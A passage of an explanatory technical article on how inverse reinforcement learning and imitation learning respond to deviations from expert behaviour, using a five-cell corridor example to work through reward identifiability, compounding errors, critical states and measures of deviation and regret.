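# How sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to departures from the expert's behaviour

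## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and three ways behaviour can deviate

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a machine learning method that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the agent can do, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the recorded behaviour of an agent, called the expert, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The method suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily put into numbers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of pilots flying helicopters, drivers in traffic and physicians whose treatment decisions contain an unspoken trade-off between risk and benefit. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis,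 2025) describes plain imitation learning as the study of how an expert acts and IRL as the study of why.

Every IRL method assumes something about how behaviour follows from reward, and no real expert satisfies that assumption everywhere. Policies trained from demonstrations are imperfect too, and sometimes act differently from the expert in a few situations. How much damage a small departure does depends on where it occurs, and on whether the damage is measured by the reward an agent loses or by the change in the reward function an algorithm infers.

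### A corridor beside a drop

IRL researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

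A robot is in a corridor of five cells, with a door at the far end and a drop along the left side. In each cell it can step forward, wait, or step left over the edge. The reward is 10 for going through the door, −100 for falling, and 0 for everything else. The episode ends when the robot goes through the door or falls. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one run through the MDP. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, and $J(\pi)$ is the average return of $\pi$. A robot that starts in cell 1 and always steps forward goes through the door on its fifth step, so its return is $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.56$. The true return is calculated with the reward the expert acts on, and the predicted return with the reward that IRL infers.

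The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $Q^*$ is the same quantity for an optimal policy. In cell 1, $Q^*$ is 6.56 for stepping forward, 5.90 for waiting (which only delays reaching the door by one step) and −100 for stepping left. Compared with stepping forward, waiting lowers the expected return by 0.66 and stepping left by 106.56.

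*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$ to describe which states a policy visits. For every transition, it gives the discounted probability that the policy makes that transition, summed over time. The forward-walking robot visits its five cells with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, and the bottom of the drop with weight 0. Expected return is the dot product $J(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$, so an error in the reward of a transition that a policy never makes has no effect on that policy's return, though it may matter a great deal for another policy.

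### The inference problem and three behavioural models

In IRL, the observer sees a policy, or trajectories sampled from it, and has to find a reward as similar as possible to the unknown true one. This requires a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy and that the algorithm can invert. Three such models dominate the literature.

The simplest model is optimality, in which the expert takes only actions that maximise $Q^*(s,a)$. Under this model the robot always steps forward, so a single recorded wait is inconsistent with the reward given above.

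Boltzmann rationality allows for noise. The expert takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, the robot in cell 1 steps forward about 66% of the time, waits about 34% of the time and almost never steps left. With $\beta = 10$, it waits about once in 700 decisions. Rearranging the formula shows how an algorithm can recover differences in value from action frequencies: $Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$.

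Maximum causal entropy (MCE) also makes the expert noisy, but by changing what the expert maximises. The expert collects reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The resulting policy is again an exponential rule, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q^S_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)$, where the soft Q-function $Q^S_\alpha$ includes future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. In practice, unlike a Boltzmann-rational expert, an MCE expert prefers situations where mistakes do little harm. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections that they might miss.

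The noise can be interpreted in more than one way. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the entropy bonus as letting an algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that no recorded trajectory is impossible under the model. Econometricians derived the same choice probabilities from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent makes no mistakes but each action carries a random payoff that only the agent can see. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts produce identical data. An observer therefore cannot tell from the recordings alone whether the robot waited in the corridor by mistake or for a reason.

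Algorithms built on these models obtain a reward in different ways. In the version of MCE IRL that Gleave and Toyer derive first, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the edge. The algorithm looks for the most random policy whose expected feature totals equal the expert's, and the multipliers that enforce this match serve as the reward weights. The older maximum-entropy method is equivalent when actions have certain outcomes. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of a policy still in training. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the classifier's output is

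$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The policy in turn learns to produce transitions that resemble the expert's, and once this adversarial training converges, $g$ is the learned reward. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) introduces inverse soft-Q learning, which avoids adversarial training. It learns one soft Q-function and derives both the policy and the reward from it, where the reward is $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')\right]$.

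### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect record of the expert's policy does not determine a unique reward function. Three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the policy ordering, which is the ranking of all policies by expected return.

Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds a term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

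$$R_2 = R_1 + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, let $\Phi$ be the cell's number in the corridor and 0 once the episode is over. The first step forward now earns 0.8, but the added terms cancel over the episode, so every policy's return from cell 1 is exactly 1 lower than before.

S'-redistribution, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average fixed. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the changes cancel:

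$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,(R_2 - R_1)(s,a,s') = 0$$

If the floor is slippery and a forward step succeeds half the time, adding 1 to the reward for success and subtracting 1 from the reward for slipping leaves the step's expected reward unchanged. The rewards of impossible transitions can take any value without affecting behaviour.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by a constant, $R_2 = c \cdot R_1$ with $c > 0$. In the example, the reward becomes 20 for the door and −200 for the fall.

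Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards give the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. STARC, their distance between rewards, is zero in exactly these cases. How much of the ordering an observer can recover depends on the behavioural model. A Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which is enough to fix the ordering. Scaling preserves the ordering but changes the noisy behaviour. For example, if the rewards in the corridor double while $\beta$ stays at 1, the share of forward steps in cell 1 rises from 66% to 79%.

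An observer learns much less from an optimal policy. Suppose the penalty for falling is 1 instead of 100. The best policy is still to walk straight to the door, so the observer sees no difference, but the ordering of other policies changes. For example, one robot waits in cell 1 for ever, with return 0, while another has a 10% chance of stepping off the edge in cell 1 and otherwise walks to the door. The second robot's expected return is −4.1 when the penalty is 100, which makes it worse than the first, and 5.8 when the penalty is 1, which makes it better.

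The result for noisy experts also has two limits. First, it assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, as if from unlimited data. With $\beta = 1$ and a penalty of only 1 for falling, the robot would step off the edge about once in 2,900 decisions in cell 1, so a hundred recorded walks would most likely contain no fall, whether the penalty was 1 or 100. Second, the equivalence holds only for one environment. Fu and colleagues point out that a shaped reward can stop producing optimal behaviour when the transition function changes, because the shaping terms no longer cancel, so they designed AIRL to learn a reward that depends only on the state.

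### Three kinds of deviation

Run-time deviation is a change in the actions of an already trained policy at some of the states it visits. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the robot step left one time in ten in cell 4, while it walks forward everywhere else. Its true return drops from 6.56 to −1.39. If the learned reward penalises a fall by 1, the predicted return drops only to 5.83, so the fault looks minor. The true and learned rewards both stay fixed, and the question is how much the deviation lowers the true return and whether the predicted return falls with it. Such deviations can also grow. Garg and colleagues note that the small errors of a policy trained by direct copying can quickly compound once it leaves the states in which it saw the expert act.

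Demonstrator deviation is a difference between how the expert acts and how the IRL algorithm assumes it acts. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes it with two behavioural models. The expert turns the true reward $R^*$ into a policy by a rule $g$, while the algorithm assumes a different rule $f$ and finds a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. This reward fits the expert's policy perfectly but may still be wrong. Suppose the expert in the corridor habitually waits in cell 3 half the time. Waiting there is worth 0.81 less than walking on, so a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and the true reward predicts that the expert waits only 31% of the time. To fit the observed behaviour, an algorithm that assumes this model must assign waiting the same value as walking on, so it changes the reward, perhaps by adding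 a bonus for waiting in cell 3. The paper studies how far the learned reward ends up from the true one, both when the assumed rule is wrong, which is called misspecification, and when the observed policy is slightly perturbed.

Contaminated demonstrations are data sets in which some trajectories do not come from the expert's normal behaviour. For example, five recordings out of a hundred might show a beginner at the controls. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that suboptimal experts can introduce bias or errors into a data set, which the learner may then reproduce, and they describe methods that adjust how much influence the demonstrations have. The question is how much a minority of trajectories can change the learned reward and the policy trained on it. Because most of the trajectories are sound, an algorithm has at least a chance of spotting the others by comparison. Demonstrator deviation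 does not allow this comparison when the same habit runs through every recording.

These questions all concern behaviour that departs from the expert's in a few places, but run-time deviation tests a reward the algorithm has already learned, whereas demonstrator deviation and contamination change what it learns. Success with the first therefore implies little about success with the other two, and vice versa. An algorithm could ignore the five bad recordings completely and still set the penalty for a fall at 1, since the ninety-five good ones contain no falls.

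### Imitation and learning what someone wants

How much an error matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse and Abate observe that when the aim is imitation, the inferred preferences need not match the expert's real ones as long as they help the imitator. They do need to match when the aim is to find out what someone wants, which Skalse and Abate call preference elicitation. Skalse and colleagues make the same distinction for ambiguity, which does no harm if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the application.

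In the corridor, a robot trained with a penalty of 1 for falling walks to the door just as well as one trained with the true penalty of 100, so it imitates the expert perfectly. But suppose the building's owner uses the learned reward to evaluate a shortcut that reaches the door in one step but carries a 10% risk of falling. Under the learned reward, the shortcut has a predicted return of 8.9, which is better than the safe route's 6.56, but its true return is −1. An engineer who only wanted to imitate the expert has the same problem when using the learned reward to check whether a deployed policy has gone wrong, because the answer depends on the value of actions the expert never took.

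## How wrong actions in a few states change the true return

An observer who knows the true reward can use the performance difference identity to calculate exactly how much a run-time deviation reduces the return. The identity splits the change in return into one term for each step that the deviating policy takes.

### The performance difference identity

Let $\pi$ be the original policy and $\pi'$ the deviating one. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is what the agent gains or loses by taking action $a$ once in $s$ and then going back to $\pi$. The identity is

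$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the expectation runs over trajectories of $\pi'$. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits Kakade and Langford (2002) with one of the first statements of it. The proof, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets out, takes a few lines. On average, the advantage at step $t$ equals $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward at that step. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up the steps. Each $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the same quantity in the next term, and what remains is the return of $\pi'$ minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, which on average is the return of $\pi$.

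*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses a version of the argument that is easier to picture. Let $\pi'$ act for the first few steps and then hand control to $\pi$. Delaying the handover by one step changes the expected return by exactly one advantage term, and after enough delays $\pi'$ acts at every step.

The loss depends on how often the deviating policy $\pi'$ reaches the changed states and on how much each wrong action there reduces the return. That reduction is calculated as if the agent followed the correct policy $\pi$ afterwards, so any further mistake adds its own term.

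We can check this with the faulty sensor from the five-cell corridor, which makes the robot step left in cell 4 one time in ten. Stepping left is worth −100 and walking on is worth 9, so stepping left has an advantage of −109. The robot reaches cell 4 with discounted weight 0.729, so the loss is 0.729 × 0.1 × 109 = 7.95, which lowers the return from 6.56 to −1.39. If the fault made the robot wait one time in ten instead, the advantage would be only −0.9 and the loss about 0.07. Stepping left therefore reduces the return by about 110 times as much as waiting, although both faults change the same share of actions in the same cell.

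### A corridor of 100 steps

Now suppose the corridor is 100 steps long, there is no discount, and the expert earns 1 for every step, for a return of 100. A robot copies the expert but has a 1% chance of taking a wrong action at each step.

If a wrong action costs only the reward for that step, every advantage is −1 and the expected return is 99.

If a wrong action ends all further reward, a mistake at step $t$ costs the $101 - t$ rewards still to come. The robot gets as far as step $t$ without a mistake with probability $0.99^{t-1}$, so the expected loss is

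$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^{t-1} \times 0.01 \times (101 - t) \approx 37.2$$

and the expected return is about 62.8. Few runs look like this average. About 37% of them contain no mistake and earn the full 100, while the others stop somewhere along the way.

Finally, suppose the robot takes a single wrong action, always on the first step, and this again ends all reward. The return is 0, whereas the same action on the last step would leave it at 99.

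In each case the robot deviates in about 1% of the states on the expert's path, but the loss ranges from 1% to 100% of the expert's return. The share of changed states is therefore a poor predictor of the loss.

### Compounding errors

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state, as in ordinary supervised learning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

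Take a task of $T$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and an expert who always picks the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action in the state the expert is in at step $i$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities, so that they add up to $\varepsilon T$. Until its first wrong action, the clone is in the same states as the expert and earns the same rewards. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. From then on it loses at most 1 per step. Adding up the steps gives

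$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon_i \le \varepsilon T^2$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a shorter, informal derivation, which is the corridor calculation with general symbols: the first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and forfeits everything after it. Since nobody can lose more than $T$, the full bound is the smaller of $T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$. With a 1% error rate, the two kinds of mistake diverge quickly as the corridor gets longer:

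| Steps | Loss if a mistake costs one step | Loss if a mistake ends all reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

The derivation uses the clone's error rate only in states that the expert visits. Elsewhere the clone has no training data, and nothing limits how badly it behaves. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives the example of a car in a video game. A small steering error takes the car off the centre of the road, where the camera images look unlike the training images, so the next steering decision is worse. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which a predictor errs with probability $\varepsilon$ when it receives the correct previous output, but in use has to work from its own outputs. For an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes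 in 100 predictions.

The loss grows roughly linearly with task length $T$ when the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose the policy's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states it visits itself, and no wrong action reduces the return by more than $u$ if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The identity then has $T$ terms, each at most $u$ times the chance of an error at that step, so the loss is at most $u\varepsilon T$. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ stays constant as tasks get longer if the expert, taking over after a mistake, soon returns to the states it would have reached anyway. In the corridor where a mistake loses one step, $u = 1$ and the bound equals the true loss of 1. Where a mistake ends all reward, $u = 100$ and the bound is no better than the quadratic one.

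Their algorithm DAgger runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each state the learner reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. This lowers the error rate in those states, but it doesn't change how much return a wrong action can lose. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the recoverability parameter $\mu$ as the largest amount by which any single action in any state can fall short of the expert's. If $\mu$ is as large as $T$, DAgger's guarantee is also quadratic in $T$.

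The same work changed how researchers read the quadratic result. Foster and colleagues proved that, for a deterministic expert and a learner that applies one policy at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the logarithmic loss grows only linearly with the length of the task. Their analysis uses the chance $\delta$ that a trajectory contains any departure from the expert. The lost return is at most $\delta T$, and the bound on $\delta$ for a given number of demonstrations does not grow with $T$. This result limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but a given rate of mistakes per step can still reduce the return as much as before, and the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound remains tight even for some MDPs with three states. Rajaraman and colleagues had found that no algorithm avoids quadratic growth in the worst case, but in their setting the expert may follow a different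 rule at every step.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which error still depends strongly on task length for cloning and less strongly for DAgger. This is probably because the learner's policy class could not represent the expert exactly, whereas Foster and colleagues' theory assumes that it can. An inexact representation seems more realistic for most robots, so it is too early to treat compounding errors as solved.

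In discounted tasks, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves that the loss of a cloned policy can grow with the square of this horizon, and gives an example where it does.

Growth can be even faster when actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot arm, because almost every action is slightly off and unstable dynamics can multiply each small error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds exponential in the length of the task. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case in which the error grows as $2^T$ for a policy that uses only the current state. A policy that commits to $k$ actions at a time can reduce this to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$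 if it fits the expert well over the whole block. For $k = 5$, the growth is still exponential, at roughly $1.43^T$.

How often real tasks are this unforgiving has to be measured. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs grew or shrank. At most states the trend was too weak or noisy to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay, and letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. The gap is a distance between trajectories, not lost return, since a gripper can end up somewhere else and still succeed. Still, the results suggest that $u$ varies a lot from state to state and that trained policies are often poor at the recovery the linear bound relies on.

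### Critical states

If the cost of a wrong action varies this much, it makes sense to look for the states where it is high. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call these critical states. A car on an empty highway can speed up or drift a little without consequence, but when the vehicle in front brakes hard, it has to brake too. Huang and colleagues give two tests for finding such states. One uses action values and marks a state as critical if

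$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}^\pi(s) > k$$

for a chosen threshold $k$, where $\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$ is the plain average of the values of all the actions in $s$. The left-hand side is the expected cost of replacing the best action with a random one for a single step, so it matches the cost part of one term in the identity. It leaves out how often the policy reaches the state. The other test uses the policy alone and marks a state as critical if the entropy of the action probabilities is low, on the reasoning that an agent trained to act as randomly as it can afford will commit to one action only where the choice matters.

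Huang and colleagues found the value test more reliable in practice than the entropy test, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment (for example, when the simulator clips extreme actions to the same value). The five-cell corridor shows another weakness of the entropy test. For a Boltzmann-rational robot with $\beta = 1$ in cell 1, entropy barely differs between a fall penalty of 100 (0.642) and a penalty of 1 (0.645), while the value gap is 35.7 with the larger penalty and 2.7 with the smaller. However, the value test depends on accurate values. Someone who computes them from a learned reward that wrongly puts the penalty at 1 will get a gap of 2.7 and may conclude that the cell needs no special care.

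*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of the action values instead of the gap. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that criticality depends on the policy as well as the state. This also follows from the identity, since $A^\pi$ assumes that the agent follows $\pi$ after the mistake. For example, a skid on ice may be critical for a novice driver but harmless for an expert who can steer out of it.

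By contrast, *CARL* (2025), a training method for language-model agents, uses high entropy to identify critical states, and reports that entropy is higher in states where the choice of action strongly affects the outcome. Both findings can hold if an agent has low entropy where it has learned that the choice matters and high entropy where it has yet to learn which action is right. Anyone using entropy to find critical states would need to know which situation applies to their agent.

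### Changing actions at chosen moments

An early experiment on trained networks predates these definitions. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and A3C, on five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They altered the screen image very slightly so that the agent would take the action it liked least. An existing attack did this at every time step. Lin and colleagues did it only when the agent had a strong preference, which they measured as

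$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

DQN learns action values rather than action probabilities, so they first converted the values into probabilities with an exponential rule. In Pong, the agent strongly prefers one action just before the ball reaches the paddle. In their illustration, a disturbance at step 84 makes the paddle move down instead of up, and the agent misses the ball. A disturbance at step 25, when the ball is far away, has no effect on the score.

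On average, disturbing 25% of the time steps reduced the reward as much as disturbing all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game except Pong. The 25% result fits the identity well, since an attacker who picks the moments with the largest gaps picks the largest terms in the sum. It is little guide to the effect of accidental faults, which don't target the worst moment or the worst action, and a quarter of all steps is far more than the 1% in the corridor. The agents learned from the game score, so the experiment involves no inferred reward.

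In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) later tested how well such a preference gap predicts the actual damage. They define true criticality as the expected drop in discounted reward when the agent takes $n$ random actions in a row and then returns to its policy. They estimated it by replaying games from the same moment many times, and compared it with a gap adapted from Lin and colleagues. The relationship was weak and noisy. In Pong, the gap of an A3C agent understated the importance of some situations, even though that agent won by close to the maximum margin of 21 points. In the shooting game Beamrider, a single random action rarely mattered unless the gap was large, but 16 in a row usually did damage even when the gap was small.

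Grushin and colleagues converted the noisy gap into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, 47% of losses occurred at moments with the lowest 5% of safety margins, so a human who supervised only those moments might prevent about half of the losses.

### Early and late deviations

In the corridor where a mistake ends all reward, an early mistake is worse simply because there is more left to lose. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, prove a general bound with a similar emphasis. They consider an attacker who falsifies what an agent observes in order to make it do something the attacker wants. Their theorem limits the attacker's gain, and if the attacker simply wants the agent to do badly, it becomes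 a limit on lost return:

$$\left(\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi')}{\sqrt{2}\,\bar{R}}\right)^2 \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi'$ is the agent's behaviour under attack, $\bar{R}$ is the largest absolute value of the reward, and $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states that the original policy reaches at step $t$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are the same. Unlike the identity, the bound uses only the states that the original policy reaches, so a designer can estimate the right-hand side without knowing which states the agent would reach under attack. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives early changes more weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a change in behaviour at step 100 counts 37% as much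 as the same change at the start.

Yamabe and colleagues define return as the plain discounted sum, and under that definition the constant in the inequality can be too small. In an endless corridor with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% chance per step of a mistake that ends all reward, the loss is about 50, while the inequality gives a limit of only about 14. The inequality does hold if one multiplies returns by $1-\gamma$, which turns them into average rewards per step and keeps the relative weights of early and late steps the same.

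Those weights describe a worst case, so early deviations may not do more harm than later ones in a particular task. In the five-cell corridor, waiting one time in ten in cell 1 lowers the true return by 0.07, while stepping left one time in ten in cell 5 lowers it by 7.2. The KL divergence is the same in both cells, and the bound gives cell 5 the lower weight because it doesn't account for how much each action reduces the return.

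Yamabe and colleagues used the theorem to design a training method that penalises sensitivity to false observations most heavily at the start of a trajectory. On ten simulated robot tasks, it earned on average 28.2% more reward on the original task than a method that applies the penalty evenly, and they report comparable robustness. The clear exception was one of the two tasks in which the robot was meant to open a drawer and the attacker wanted it closed, or the reverse. On that task, labelled drawer-close, the attacker's reward was 4 with the even penalty but 4,860 with the early-weighted one, about as high as with no defence. The same task had the largest gain in ordinary performance, 96.5%, and without it the average gain is about 21%.

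## How deviation and reward error are measured

The size of a deviation, the drop in return it causes and the error in the learned reward are separate quantities, and researchers measure each in several ways. A deviation can be large by one measure and negligible by another, so two papers can disagree about how sensitive IRL is just because they use different measures.

### The size of a deviation

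The simplest measure is the share of visited states in which the behaviour changes, but it counts a slight shift in the action probabilities the same as a complete reversal. The KL divergence also takes into account how far the probabilities move. For an expert policy $\pi$ and a deviating policy $\pi'$ in state $s$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)}$$

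Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use KL divergence to define two distances between the demonstrator's real policy and the policy an algorithm assumes. The worst-case policy divergence is the largest KL divergence in any state, under any reward the algorithm considers. The weighted policy divergence uses only the true reward and averages over the states the demonstrator visits, giving earlier visits more weight. The same formulas can compare a trained policy with a faulty version of itself.

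Suppose the expert chooses between two actions and takes the better one with probability 0.99. A deviating policy swaps the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 in 1% of the states the expert visits. In those states the divergence is $0.98 \times \log 99 \approx 4.5$, and everywhere else it is 0, so the average is only about 0.045. Two other deviations are useful for comparison:

| Deviation | Share of visits affected | Largest divergence in any state | Weighted divergence |
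|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in 1% of visited states | 1% | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| Wrong action goes from 1% to 7.3% in every state | 100% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Swap only in states the expert never visits | 0% | 4.5 | 0 |

The first two deviations have the same weighted divergence, but the second produces over six times as many extra wrong actions in the expert's states. The third has a weighted divergence of zero, although a robot that strays into one of the states it affects will almost always do the wrong thing.

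The divergence depends on the order of the two policies in the formula. It is infinite if the demonstrator sometimes takes an action that the assumed model rules out. The expert who waits in cell 3 of the corridor half the time has an infinite divergence from a model of perfect optimality, but a divergence of only 0.08 in that cell from a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$.

Hong and colleagues use the worst-case divergence for a negative result and the weighted one for a positive result, which makes both results stronger. A large reward error is more surprising if the two policies are close in every state, and a guarantee is more useful if it only requires the policies to be close on average.

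Skalse and Abate allow other distances between policies, such as the Euclidean distance between action probabilities or between occupancy measures, or the KL divergence between whole trajectories. The trajectory version adds up the divergence from every step, so an average of 0.045 per step becomes 4.5 over 100 undiscounted steps. Readers therefore need to know which version is reported. The KL divergence also doesn't measure how much return a wrong action loses. In cell 4, a policy that waits one time in ten has the same divergence from always walking forward as a policy that steps off the edge one time in ten, but the second loses about 110 times as much return.

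### Lost return and regret

Raw losses are hard to compare between tasks, because one game may award 20 points and another 20,000. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, therefore divides the loss by the distance between the agent's normal score and the lowest score in the game:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{x_{\text{normal}} - x_{\text{disturbed}}}{x_{\text{normal}} - x_{\text{lowest}}}$$

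Here $x_{\text{normal}}$ is the agent's score without interference and $x_{\text{disturbed}}$ is its score when someone disturbs what it observes. The lowest score is fixed for each game and does not depend on the experiment. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent's score fell to the lowest score. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, an agent that drops from 21 to −20.8 has an impact of 41.8/42, or 0.995. Dividing by the normal score alone would give a meaningless loss of 199%.

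An impact well below 1 can still mean that the agent has lost all its skill. Suppose a game's minimum score is 0 and random play earns a third of the trained agent's score. If disturbances reduce the agent to random play, the impact is only 0.67. The averages can also be imprecise. Over ten runs of the game James Bond, Korkmaz reports an impact of 0.451 for one attack, with a standard error of 0.231.

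Normalisation can also change how a learned reward compares with the true one. In the five-cell corridor, the faulty sensor in cell 4 lowers the true return by 7.95. Possible returns range from −100 to 6.56, so the normalised loss is 7.5%. If the learned reward sets the penalty for falling at 1, the predicted loss is 0.73 out of a range of 7.56, or 9.6%. The learned reward therefore understates the raw loss elevenfold but slightly overstates the normalised loss. Raw losses are only comparable if the two rewards use the same scale, which many IRL methods do not guarantee, so it makes sense to report both raw and normalised losses where possible.

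Regret measures how much true return is lost by relying on the wrong reward. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward $R_1$, and $J_2$ under the learned reward $R_2$. If someone replaces $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ because $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$, the regret is $J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)$. Usually $\pi_1$ is the best policy for the true reward and $\pi_2$ the best for the learned one, but Skalse and Abate allow any pair that meets this condition and compare the regret with the full range of true returns, $\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)$. In the corridor, an owner who switches from the safe route to the risky shortcut because its return under the learned reward is at least as high has a regret of 6.56 − (−1) = 7.56. The impact $\mathcal{I}$ does not involve a learned reward, so a large impact is not evidence that IRL inferred the wrong reward.

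### Why Euclidean distance misleads

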